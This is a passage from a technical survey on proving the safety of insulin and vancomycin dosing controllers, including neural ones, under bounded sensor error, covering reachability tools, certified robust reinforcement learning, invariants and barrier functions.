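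Suppose a tool bounds the dose and the patient's response separately. If b is 10 mg/dL and glucose starts within 10 mg/dL of the target, readings are within 20 of the target and corrections are within 2, so the tool computes a bound of 12 on the next deviation. This calculation omits the fact that large downward corrections happen only when the reading is high, so the bound grows to 53 mg/dL after 12 steps and about 18 million after 144, although the true limit is still 10.

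The remedy is to express the dose as a function of the state, here 0.1·d + 0.1·e, and substitute it into the patient's equation before computing any range. For a network, linear relaxation gives upper and lower linear bounds on the dose that can replace this formula.

In the first loop, the worst error is a constant one. This changes when insulin acts with a delay. Suppose each step lasts half an hour, and the controller corrects half of what it reads, but the correction arrives one step late:

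d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.5·(d(k−1) + e(k−1)).

A single error of 1 mg/dL, lasting one step, changes later glucose by −0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.0625, 0 and so on. This sequence is the loop's impulse response, h. It changes sign because the late correction overshoots. The effects of separate errors add up in a linear loop, so the worst case gives each error the sign that makes its effect push in the same direction as the others:

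largest deviation = b × (|h(1)| + |h(2)| + |h(3)| + …).

The absolute values add up to 5/3, while the signed values add up to −1. A constant error of 10 mg/dL therefore shifts glucose by 10 mg/dL, but an error that switches between +10 and −10 every four steps can shift it by almost 17. Because four steps last two hours, limiting how fast the error may change would hardly reduce the harm.

For a target of 110 mg/dL and a floor of 70, a constant error could be as large as 40 mg/dL. If the error can vary, the limit for this loop falls to 24, even with no meals and glucose starting at the target. A controller that corrects a quarter of the deviation or less avoids this problem, because the loop does not overshoot and the sum returns to 1. With a controller that corrects the full deviation, the oscillation never dies out, and the effect of even a tiny error can build up without limit.

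Random error sequences rarely come close to the worst one, because the effects of their errors mostly cancel. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simulated a rover with 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that their verification method found.

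### One wrong reading affects many doses

A policy with a memory uses each reading more than once. RL4BG's window holds 48 readings, so one wrong reading affects 48 doses in a row. The simplest analysis lets every reading in the window take any allowed error at every decision. This is sound, but it includes impossible cases in which the same reading is 10 too high for one dose and 10 too low for the next.

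Suppose true glucose is steady and sensor error changes each dose by

0.01·e(k) + 0.02·(e(k) − e(k−1)) units,

where the second term comes from a controller that responds to the trend. With errors of up to 10 mg/dL, one dose can change by 0.5 units. If each decision has new errors, twelve doses can add 6 units. But when each reading keeps its error, the trend terms cancel except at the two ends, and the most that twelve doses can add is

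0.01·120 + 0.02·20 = 1.6 units.

To get the smaller figure, the analysis has to include the stored readings in the state. Zonotopes are convenient for this because they describe each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The error in one reading can then be a single unknown that appears in many doses. Eight hours of readings add 96 unknowns. Tools usually merge the least important ones to save time, which again loses some of the connections between quantities.

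The loop's state then becomes large. For RL4BG with the Dalla Man model, it would consist of 48 readings, 48 doses and 10 patient variables.

### Tools for loops with a neural network

Several tools combine a network verifier with a method for differential equations. They differ mainly in how they describe sets:

| Tool | Through the network | Through the patient or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | Treats a smooth network as a system of equations; version 2.0 uses Taylor models | Taylor models |
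| NNV | Star sets (shapes defined by linear constraints) | Zonotopes, computed by CORA |
| POLAR | Taylor models and polynomial approximations | Taylor models |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides | Polynomial zonotopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear relaxation | Taylor models |

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for such loops. In 2026 its entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. All of them ran on the same hardware. These are some of the results, with times in seconds for successful proofs:

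| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | Not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

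The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but training one of them on whole sets of inputs let CORA verify it about 180 times faster than the other. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

The hardest benchmarks have few variables. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart by choosing an action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved that the controller works only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the sets grow. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write that acting more often usually improves control but adds steps at which the approximation error can accumulate. Twelve hours of insulin dosing takes 144 steps at five-minute intervals and 48 at fifteen-minute intervals,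 so a designer might accept slightly slower control to get a proof.

The model also has to get the timing of the doses right. The fourth entrant, immrax, models the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found that the same network fails when it acts continuously.

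None of the 12 benchmarks is medical. The networks have at most 12 inputs and 1,000 neurons. They receive the exact state, so the results don't show how well the tools handle sensor error. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025.

Lin and colleagues included error in the state estimate. Their method works backward from the unsafe states on a grid to find the points from which some allowed error could lead to them. At each point, α,β-CROWN bounds the network's possible outputs when its state estimate is wrong. They compared this method with NNV on a rover whose position estimate could be off by half a meter in each direction. The set of starting states that could not be certified was 1.9 times as large with NNV as with their method for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. This difference is largely due to the wrapping effect, because NNV replaced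 its set with a box at every step.

A grid works well for three variables, since 100 points per variable make a million points in total. It would be useful for a policy without memory combined with the minimal model. For the ten variables of the Dalla Man model, a grid with the same spacing would have 10^20 points.

### An insulin controller with five rates

Chen and colleagues came closest to the claim that a certificate requires, although their controller is a simple set of rules. It switches among five fixed insulin rates as the sensor reading rises past 80, 120, 180 and 300 mg/dL, and switches back when the reading falls to 5 mg/dL below each threshold. They designed it as a test problem and do not propose it for patients.

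The patient model has ten variables and one fixed set of parameters. At the start, the patient has a glucose level between 120 and 160 mg/dL and eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, then eats nothing for 12 hours. Sensor error can take any value within ±10 mg/dL at each of the 144 readings. The researchers acknowledge that faults can be much larger, but argue that no algorithm can perform well under large errors because it cannot distinguish a faulty reading from an accurate one.

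They used Flow*, a tool that computes reachable sets with Taylor models. At each reading, the analysis follows every rate that some allowed error could trigger, and then merges the resulting sets into one box. They tried two sets of rates:

| | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin rates, lowest to highest | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Run time without sensor error | 239 seconds | 316 seconds |
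| Run time with sensor error | 264 seconds | 223 seconds |
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never above 300 mg/dL | Not proved | Proved |
| Glucose from 70 to 180 in the last two hours | Not proved | Not proved |

With the lower rates, the computed set went above 300 mg/dL but no simulation did, so this may be a false alarm. The paper describes the last property as violated, but the computed sets by themselves show only that the tool could not prove it.

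The proof takes a few minutes and shows that glucose stays at or above 70 for half a day under any pattern of sensor error within ±10. This is a strong result for such a detailed model. Its main weakness is that it covers only one virtual patient. The ±10 bound is also small compared with the errors of real sensors. Anyone repeating the study would need the original code, because the printed equations, presumably through a misprint, make insulin under the skin grow without limit.

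Chen and colleagues describe an older study that covered ranges of patients instead. It used the SMT solver dReal to find patient parameters and controller settings for which a PID controller is safe during surgery, but it left out meals and sensor noise.

### A PID controller and models from patient data

Kushner, Bortz and colleagues avoided physiological equations altogether. They fitted simple models to overnight records from a home trial with 50 patients and 40 nights each, and then analyzed a published PID algorithm that is the basis of a Medtronic system. Each model predicts a range of glucose. For one patient, the model for an hour ahead was

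G(t+60) = 0.62·G(t) + 0.58·G(t−60) − 16.08·I(t−60) + w,

where I is the insulin still active in the body, in units, and w can be anything from −28 to 28 mg/dL. Several such models with different delays have to hold at the same time, which narrows the range.

Because the models are linear and the PID algorithm is linear apart from its dose limits, the whole loop can be written as one mixed-integer program. The solver searches for the highest and lowest glucose the loop could reach over five hours, starting from any recent history with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0.5 to 4 units of active insulin. Each solve took 0.6 minutes on average.

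With the standard rule for setting the controller's strength, the analysis ruled out high glucose for 38 of 44 patients but ruled out hypoglycemia for only 2. Kushner and colleagues then derived a new rule that also uses HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months. With the new rule, 82% of patients stayed within bounds.

These bounds are less certain than those from Flow* because the range for w is a statistical estimate that covers four standard deviations of the model's past errors. On data held back from fitting, about 95% of glucose values were within the predicted range, and for one patient only 89% were. At a rate of 95%, about three of the 60 values in a five-hour run would be outside the range.

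The bounds may also be too pessimistic. Commercial systems add safety features that the published equations omit, such as stopping insulin when the system predicts low glucose. Kushner and colleagues note that patients in clinical trials did better than their analysis suggests.

The data consist of sensor readings, which is a more serious limitation for a certificate about sensor error. The models therefore predict future readings, and the analysis bounds those readings instead of true glucose. The new rule also makes the controller respond more strongly, by a factor of 1.6 at an HbA1c of 8, which makes it more sensitive to wrong readings.

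The printed constraints also have a flaw. They are meant to hold the dose at the maximum when the PID formula gives a higher value. But if the maximum is 3 units and the formula gives 4, one constraint requires a dose of at least 4 and another requires at most 3. The solver would discard such a run as impossible, so the computed range could miss real behavior. It would also discard runs in which the formula gives a value below −3, which could happen when glucose is low and falling fast. A second 0-or-1 variable at each step would fix this, and the researchers' code may already handle it correctly.

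Other work on PID controllers treats meals as random and bounds the probability of staying safe. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) uses SMT solvers to find controller settings that provably meet such a bound. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019), the goal was a 95% chance of keeping glucose between about 72 and 288 mg/dL. The best controller came very close, with a 99% confidence interval of 94.2% to 99.2% for that probability.

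### Neural insulin policies

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a neural insulin policy keeps glucose safe over time under bounded sensor error. The closest proof for neural dosing is Sirman and colleagues' proof for vancomycin.

Some recent insulin papers describe checks weaker than a formal proof as verification. In the "predictive verification" step of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned model forecasts glucose for each of the most promising doses, and the controller penalizes any dose whose forecast crosses a threshold. The thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits to allow for forecast errors, but this does not prove that the margin is large enough. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) also relies on a neural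 forecast to judge whether a dose is safe. In both designs, a wrong sensor reading could mislead both the policy and the safety check.

A first proof seems feasible for a very small policy. Chen and colleagues have shown that the patient model, the error set and a 12-hour horizon are manageable, and a network that uses the last two or three readings could replace their five-rate rule. The competition tools handle networks with more inputs than that, though mostly for 50 steps or fewer. A proof for a policy like RL4BG is much further off, because RL4BG has 96 inputs, eight times the most that any network in the competition has.

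## Certifying the reward or failure rate of a reinforcement learning policy

A policy like RL4BG is too large for current reachability tools, but a simulator can run it thousands of times. Several methods turn such runs, or bounds on the network alone, into guarantees about how a policy performs when its readings are wrong. These methods use no equations for the patient, but they guarantee only an average score or a probability of success, which is weaker than a proof that glucose always stays safe.

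### A decision process with altered readings

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the policy picks an action, and that action and the current state s determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary that can show the policy any state from a set B(s). The policy acts on the state it is shown, while the system continues from the true state s.

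For an insulin policy, the state s contains true glucose, the insulin in the body and the readings in the policy's memory. B(s) might allow an error of up to 10 mg/dL in the newest reading. If the error can change by only 2 mg/dL between readings, s must also contain the previous error, because B(s) can depend only on s.

The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of the expected value of [r + γ·V(s′)],

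where the policy acts on o, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Solving this equation requires the probability of every next state, which amounts to a patient model.

The same paper gives a bound that avoids the patient model. If errors change the policy's action probabilities by at most d (0 for no change, 1 for no overlap), the loss of value is at most

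2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R·d,

where R is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 this is about 19,800·R·d. No policy can lose more than 200·R in total, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 1%. RL4BG in testing gives one exact dose for each history, so d is 1 as soon as an error changes the dose at all, and the bound is useless.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a policy that acts at random can do better under attack than any deterministic policy. In their example, the adversary makes a deterministic policy choose the wrong action in every state, but can't influence a random policy that ignores its observations.

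*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) reverses the problem by looking for the largest change in the sensor's behavior that a policy can tolerate before its value falls by more than a set amount. This would be useful for choosing a sensor, but it again requires a full model of the system, including the patient.

### Choosing the dose with the best worst case

The earliest of these methods, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), changes how the controller picks its action. It uses a trained network that estimates the value of each available action, meaning the total future reward expected after taking it. At each step, linear relaxation gives a lower bound on each action's value over all states that could have produced the observation. The controller then takes the action with the highest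 lower bound.

Suppose the sensor reads 160 mg/dL and can be off by 20, and a network estimates these values for three doses:

| Dose (units) | Value at a true 140 | Value at a true 160 | Value at a true 180 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −9 | −15 | −15 |
| 1 | −9 | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −30 | −4 | −2 | −30 |

An ordinary controller trusts the reading and gives 2 units. Certified selection gives 1 unit, because its worst case is the mildest. (The real method bounds the values over the whole interval from 140 to 180.)

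An extended version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), adds a certificate for each choice that limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the chosen action's lower bound, which in the example is −2 − (−10) = 8.

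Both the choice and the certificate depend on the network's estimates of value. If its estimate of how dangerous 1 unit is is wrong, the certificate is wrong too. Lütjens and colleagues state that they assume a perfectly learned value function. The method also needs a short list of actions, so RL4BG's continuous dose would have to be divided into steps.

Certified selection helped in simulation. On a task that scores up to 200 for balancing a pole on a cart, random errors in the observations cut the average score from 199 to 141, and certified selection raised it back to 180. In a second task, a vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Lütjens and colleagues found that assuming a larger error reduced collisions, but when the assumed error exceeded about 0.1 meters, the vehicle drove away from the obstacle and never reached the goal. An insulin controller that assumed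 very large errors might likewise withhold insulin indefinitely, because any dose would be dangerous at some true glucose level within the assumed error.

### Adding noise to the readings

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the outcome of a whole run instead of each action. Its method, policy smoothing, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy uses it.

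The derivation starts with a run with only one reading. Let z be the noise plus any sensor error, so that z is centered on 0 if there is no error and on e if the error is e. The policy, the patient and the meals are the same in both cases, so the error can change the outcome only by changing how likely different values of z are.

Suppose runs succeed with probability p when there is no error. The error does the most harm if success occurs at exactly the values of z that it makes less likely. The error multiplies the probability density at z by

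exp((e·z − e²/2)/σ²),

which rises with z when e is positive. In the worst case, then, the run succeeds whenever z is below some cutoff c and fails above it. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Since success without an error has probability p,

Φ(c/σ) = p, so c = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With the error, z is centered on e, and the probability of success becomes

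Φ((c − e)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ).

For a fixed sequence of errors e(1), …, e(T), the noise spreads equally in all T dimensions. Only the length of the error sequence matters, which is its Euclidean size

D = √(e(1)² + … + e(T)²).

Real sensor errors are not fixed in advance. The error from sensor lag depends on how fast glucose is changing, which depends on earlier doses and therefore on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that the result still holds. They work backward from the end of the run. Once everything before the last two errors is fixed, only the combined size of those two matters, so a single error of that size in the earlier reading gives the same worst case. Repeating this step moves the whole error into the first reading, where the argument for one reading applies. For any sequence of errors of total size D,

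probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

The policy has to add noise to each reading only once and store the noisy value. If RL4BG added fresh noise to all 48 stored readings at every dose, each error would count up to 48 times and D would be about seven times as large.

### An hour and a day of sensor error

Let success mean that true glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL during a run. Suppose 99.9% of runs succeed with noise of σ = 20 mg/dL, and each reading can then be off by another 10 mg/dL. An hour has 12 readings, so D = 10·√12 ≈ 35 and

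Φ(3.09 − 1.73) = Φ(1.36) ≈ 0.91.

| Time with errors of 10 mg/dL | Readings | D (mg/dL) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 35 | 91% |
| 3 hours | 36 | 60 | 54% |
| 8 hours | 96 | 98 | 4% |
| 1 day | 288 | 170 | 0.000003% |

The times in the table are how long the errors last, and the run can be longer. If p is 99.9% for eight-hour runs, the 91% guarantee covers any hour of errors within those eight hours and the insulin's effect afterwards. This makes smoothing better suited to short faults than to calibration errors, which last for days.

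Even a 50% guarantee for a full day would require a failure rate under noise of about 1 in 10^17, which is too low to establish by simulation in practice. Establishing p = 99.9% with 95% confidence already takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Keeping the 91% guarantee for a full day would take noise of about 98 mg/dL, which is also impractical.

The bound cannot be improved without using some knowledge of the patient, because it is exact for a one-step game, constructed by Kumar and colleagues, in which the first observation decides everything. Most of the effect of an insulin dose is gone after several hours, so an error in the morning should matter little by night, but the bound does not use this. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem with the video game Pong. When they played for a single point, the noisy policy's guaranteed score was higher than the ordinary policy's score under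 attack, but for a full game to 21 points the certificate was useless, even though one point has little effect on the next.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar bound on percentiles of the reward for errors of at most ε in each of H observations, where D becomes ε·√H. In the one-hour example, the median reward under attack is at least the 4th percentile of the reward under noise alone. The paper's bound on the average reward is much looser and guarantees nothing for the same hour, because it subtracts 1.38 times the entire range of possible rewards.

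They also certify individual actions, by averaging the network's value estimates over many noisy copies of the input. If the values are scaled from 0 to 1 and the best two are q1 and q2, the choice cannot change for errors of Euclidean size up to

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)).

With σ = 20, q1 = 0.52 and q2 = 0.50, this is 0.5 mg/dL, spread over all the readings in the policy's memory. Neighboring insulin doses would often have values as close as q1 and q2. Switching between them may be harmless, so Wu and colleagues follow every action that an error could trigger and report the lowest total reward. On the video game Freeway, this bound matched the reward under actual attacks over a wide range of error sizes, but on Pong it was useful only for small errors. The search requires a system that responds identically every time, and the number of branches can double at every dose.

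### What the noise costs

Smoothing certifies the noisy policy, so the guarantee would no longer apply if a manufacturer tested with noise and then removed it from the product. The sensor's own noise cannot replace the added noise, because the proof needs independent Gaussian noise of a known size.

Noise of 20 mg/dL is severe for a glucose controller. The noise in the G6 error model typically changes by about 3.6 mg/dL between readings, whereas the change in the added noise between two readings has a standard deviation of 28 mg/dL. This affects controllers that respond to trends most. The simple forecaster 7·y0 − 6·y1, which extends the latest trend for 30 minutes, would have a random error with a standard deviation of 184 mg/dL. A policy trained with this noise would have to average over many readings, which would delay its response to unannounced meals.

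The noise also raises the average dose, because a pump can't deliver a negative one. Suppose a policy gives no insulin up to 120 mg/dL and increases the dose steadily above that. When the true glucose is 120, half the noisy readings are too high and lead to some insulin, while the other half lead to none. The average dose is then what the policy would give for a reading of 128.

How much this affects glucose depends on how strongly the controller corrects deviations and with what delay. If it corrects a tenth of each deviation without delay, noise of 20 mg/dL makes true glucose vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 mg/dL. If it corrects half of each deviation every half hour, one step late, the standard deviation is 15.5 mg/dL. With a target of 110 mg/dL, glucose would then fall below 70 at about one step in 200, or once every four days, even without sensor error. The controller could not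 achieve the assumed p of 99.9% over a full day. This is a pessimistic case, because a controller with readings every five minutes could average out more of the noise, but it shows that p and σ can't be chosen separately.

### Average reward and rare lows

A certificate for average reward can hide the events that matter most. Suppose one controller scores 0 on 999 days and −100 on one day, when the patient has severe hypoglycemia, and another scores −1 every day. The first has the better average, −0.1 compared with −1.

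Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, developed a general way to certify the average reward of a noisy policy. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, later extended it to a score that penalizes rare bad outcomes more heavily. For a total reward X, the score is

(1/β)·log(E[exp(β·X)]), with β below 0.

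For small β, this is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −0.1, the controller with the one terrible day scores about −31 and the steady one scores −1.

To bound this score, one needs an upper limit on the average of W = exp(β·X) under sensor errors. The method first limits how far errors can shift the probabilities of whole runs, using a divergence, which is a measure of how different two distributions are. A convex function φ defines the divergence, and ε′ is its largest allowed value. The theorem then gives

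−E[W with errors] ≥ max over ξ > 0 and η of ξ·(η − E[φ*(η + ε′ + W/ξ)]),

where φ*(x) is the largest value of x·y − φ(y) over positive y. The average on the right involves only runs without sensor errors, so simulation can estimate it. Li and colleagues use a small batch of runs to choose ξ and η, then a larger batch to estimate the average, with a margin for 99% confidence. (Their printed pseudocode applies the exponential after every step instead of once to the total reward, presumably a misprint.)

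To calculate ε′, Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation is wrong. For limits on Euclidean size, this loses no generality, because Kumar and colleagues had proved that putting the whole error in the first observation is the worst case. The choice of divergence affects the guarantee more. For limits on the sum of absolute errors, Li and colleagues use total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, which is at most 2·Φ(D/2σ) − 1. With D = 35 and σ = 20 this is 0.61, so a policy with a 99.9% success rate would be guaranteed a rate of only about 39% under sensor error, compared with 91% from the smoothing formula.

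The experiments covered landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than policies trained for the best average. In the landing task, scores improved as the value of β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the policy had become too cautious. In the repair task, cautious policies repaired the machine earlier, so a wrong observation was less likely to change the decision. The advantage of cautious policies was greatest for large errors, but some of those results are hard to interpret. The landing task, for example, used noise of 0.05 and total errors of up to 1. When the error is 20 times the noise, a method that uses only the outcomes of noisy runs can certify almost nothing.

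For hypoglycemia, a certifier can avoid choosing β by applying the smoothing formula directly to the event that glucose stays above 70, or above 54. This bounds how often a low occurs, but not how deep it is.

### What simulated runs can establish

None of the experiments by Lütjens, Kumar, Wu, Li and their colleagues involved glucose. Smoothing would be straightforward to apply to an insulin policy, since it works with a network of any size and a simulator of any complexity, but the result would be difficult to interpret.

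The success rate p is an average over the patients in the simulator. If the controller fails in 3% of runs on one of 30 virtual patients and never fails on the others, the overall success rate is still 99.9%. A certifier should therefore estimate p separately for each patient, which takes about 90,000 runs for 30 patients at 3,000 runs each. Even these estimates would not cover any other patients. Measuring p in real people would avoid the simulator, but it would require deliberately corrupting their glucose readings thousands of times.

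Without patient equations, the guarantee is also much weaker. Chen and colleagues ruled out low glucose in their virtual patient for 12 hours with sensor errors of up to 10 mg/dL. For the same errors, smoothing with p = 99.9% and σ = 20 guarantees success in only 0.2% of runs.

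## Proving safety without a time limit

The proof by Chen and colleagues covers 12 hours, but patients use insulin systems for years. Extending the proof adds steps to the computation, and the computed sets tend to widen at each step. One way to prove safety without a time limit is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

### Invariants

Such a set is an invariant. Write x for the full state of patient and controller, including insulin in the body and stored readings. Write F(x, e, w) for the state one dosing step later, when the sensor error is e and the food eaten is w. A set C proves safety for all time if

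- every starting state is in C,
- glucose is safe in every state in C, and stays safe until the next step,
- F(x, e, w) is in C for every x in C and every allowed e and w.

The patient starts in C, and a patient in C at one step is still in C at the next, so by induction the patient stays in C at every step. The third condition covers a single step, so approximation errors do not accumulate over hundreds of steps.

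The simplest loop from the reachability analysis is d(k+1) = 0.9·d(k) − 0.1·e(k). If sensor errors are at most b, the set of all deviations of at most b from the target is invariant, meaning that a deviation that starts in the set stays in it. A larger error bound requires a larger set, which must still fit above the glucose floor.

The set of all safe states is usually not an invariant, because insulin already delivered can still take glucose below the floor. Even the earlier loop with a delayed correction,

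d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.5·(d(k−1) + e(k−1)),

has no invariant of the form "d is at most r", because a deviation of r that follows one of −r leads to 1.5r, even with a perfect sensor. The set has to limit pairs of successive deviations. For insulin it has to exclude combinations such as moderate glucose with a lot of active insulin.

Checking a proposed set is easier than finding one. To find one, Ravanbakhsh (2018), in *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, starts with a formula that has unknown coefficients, uses a solver to look for states where a candidate fails, and uses those failures to choose the next candidate. Reachability analysis can also produce an invariant. If the set computed after some number of steps fits inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there.

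### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes the set with a formula h(x) that is positive inside C, zero on its edge and negative outside. The system cannot leave C if

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

throughout C, for some positive constant α. Suppose h = G − 70 and α = 0.02 per minute. Glucose may then fall by 1 mg/dL per minute at 120, by 0.2 at 80, and not at all at 70. (Engineers also use barrier functions to correct a controller's output while it runs.)

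With an imperfect sensor, the controller doesn't know h(x). *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) therefore requires a single control input that is safe for every state the measurement allows. If X(y) is the set of states that could produce the reading y, the controller's output u has to satisfy

dh/dt + α·h(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X(y).

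In the example, a reading of 100 mg/dL with an error of up to 15 could mean a true 85, so the fastest allowed fall is 0.3 mg/dL per minute instead of 0.6. At a reading of 85, no fall is allowed. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) lets the error bound vary with the state and over time, which would suit glucose sensors because their accuracy depends on the glucose level.

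*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead strengthens the barrier condition in advance, so that the controller can treat its estimate as exact and stay safe despite small errors. A stronger condition gives a better guarantee, but one that is too strong makes the controller's output swing widely in response to tiny changes in the estimate. That would be a serious drawback with a noisy glucose sensor.

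### A network proof that includes sensor error

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do, to prove an invariant for a network that steers a simulated car in a crosswind. Vehicle turns one specification into queries for a network verifier and a statement for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The road is 6 meters wide. The position sensor can be off by 0.25 meters, and the wind speed can change by at most 1 meter per step. The network receives the latest reading s1 and the previous one s0, and outputs a change in velocity v. The verifier has to prove that

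|v + 2·s1 − s0| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the center. The range extends past the edge of the road because a car at the edge, 3 meters out, can produce a reading of 3.25.

Substituting this into the car's equations gives the next position as the sum of four terms: the quantity inside the bars (less than 1.25), the change in wind (at most 1), twice the latest sensor error (at most 0.5) and the previous sensor error (at most 0.25). The limit of 1.25 keeps the total below 3, so the car stays on the road. The proof assistant Agda checks the induction over any number of steps. With a perfect sensor, the limit on the network could be 2 instead of 1.25.

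### A neural controller for vancomycin

Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle to verify a neural network that doses vancomycin, a drug that treats severe infections but can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours, and the theorem is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long treatment lasts.

The drug model treats the body as one well-mixed compartment. A dose D taken by mouth produces, after t hours, the concentration

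C(D, t) = D·ka/(V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka is the absorption rate, ke the elimination rate and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The formula for the peak simplifies to m·D, with m = e^(−ke·t*)/V. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses.

If c is the current concentration and f(c) the network's dose, the rule is

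c + m·f(c) ≤ C_safe.

Suppose ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 liters and the limit is 20 mg/L. A 1,000 mg dose then raises the concentration by 15.5 mg/L at its peak, which comes after 2.6 hours. A patient already at 8 mg/L may receive up to 775 mg.

The proof that this rule is enough works dose by dose and assumes that doses are at least t* apart. When a new dose is due, every earlier dose is therefore past its peak. The contribution from earlier doses can only fall from c, and the new dose adds at most m·f(c), so the total stays within C_safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Rocq for any valid ka, ke and V.

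The rule does not involve time, and it is linear once m is set to a number, so the network verifier Marabou can check it. The network has five inputs (concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and about 9,100 parameters. It learned from simulations in which a rule-based controller treated 50 virtual patients. The check covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7,500 to 20,000 white blood cells per microliter. Some of the sickest patients would fall outside these ranges.

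Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so the researchers split the rule into two checks. When the current concentration is at most 99% of the limit, C_safe, that concentration plus the new peak must be strictly below C_safe. When it is in the last 1% below the limit, the dose must be below a small threshold, and the proof treats such a dose as zero. A third check requires every dose to be positive, which the researchers ensured by adding a small constant to the network's output.

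Sirman and colleagues describe the controller as formally verified from end to end, but they report no run times and no results for the individual checks. The checks plausibly succeeded, since verifiers routinely handle the ACAS Xu networks, which are slightly larger and also have five inputs. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that always gave a negligible dose would pass all three checks.

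Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, without a proof that Rocq could check. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the theorem, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem also leaves out any vancomycin already in the patient's blood at the start. The first dose accounts for this drug, but the theorem's total includes only the controller's doses. If the body has finished absorbing the initial drug, the amount will only decline, and adding a term for it should close the gap.

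The patient model is a larger concern. The Rocq proof covers any patient's constants, but each run of the network check uses only one set, which has to be right. If V is 40 liters rather than 50, the 775 mg dose takes the patient from 8 to 23 mg/L. The model also describes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

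### Allowing for a wrong concentration

The theorem assumes the measured concentration is exact. Allowing for a bounded error requires a small change. The derivation below uses the same drug model but is not a result in the paper.

Suppose the reading y can differ from the true concentration c by up to ε. The true level could be as high as y + ε, so the dose has to be safe there:

y + ε + m·f(y) ≤ C_safe whenever f(y) > 0.

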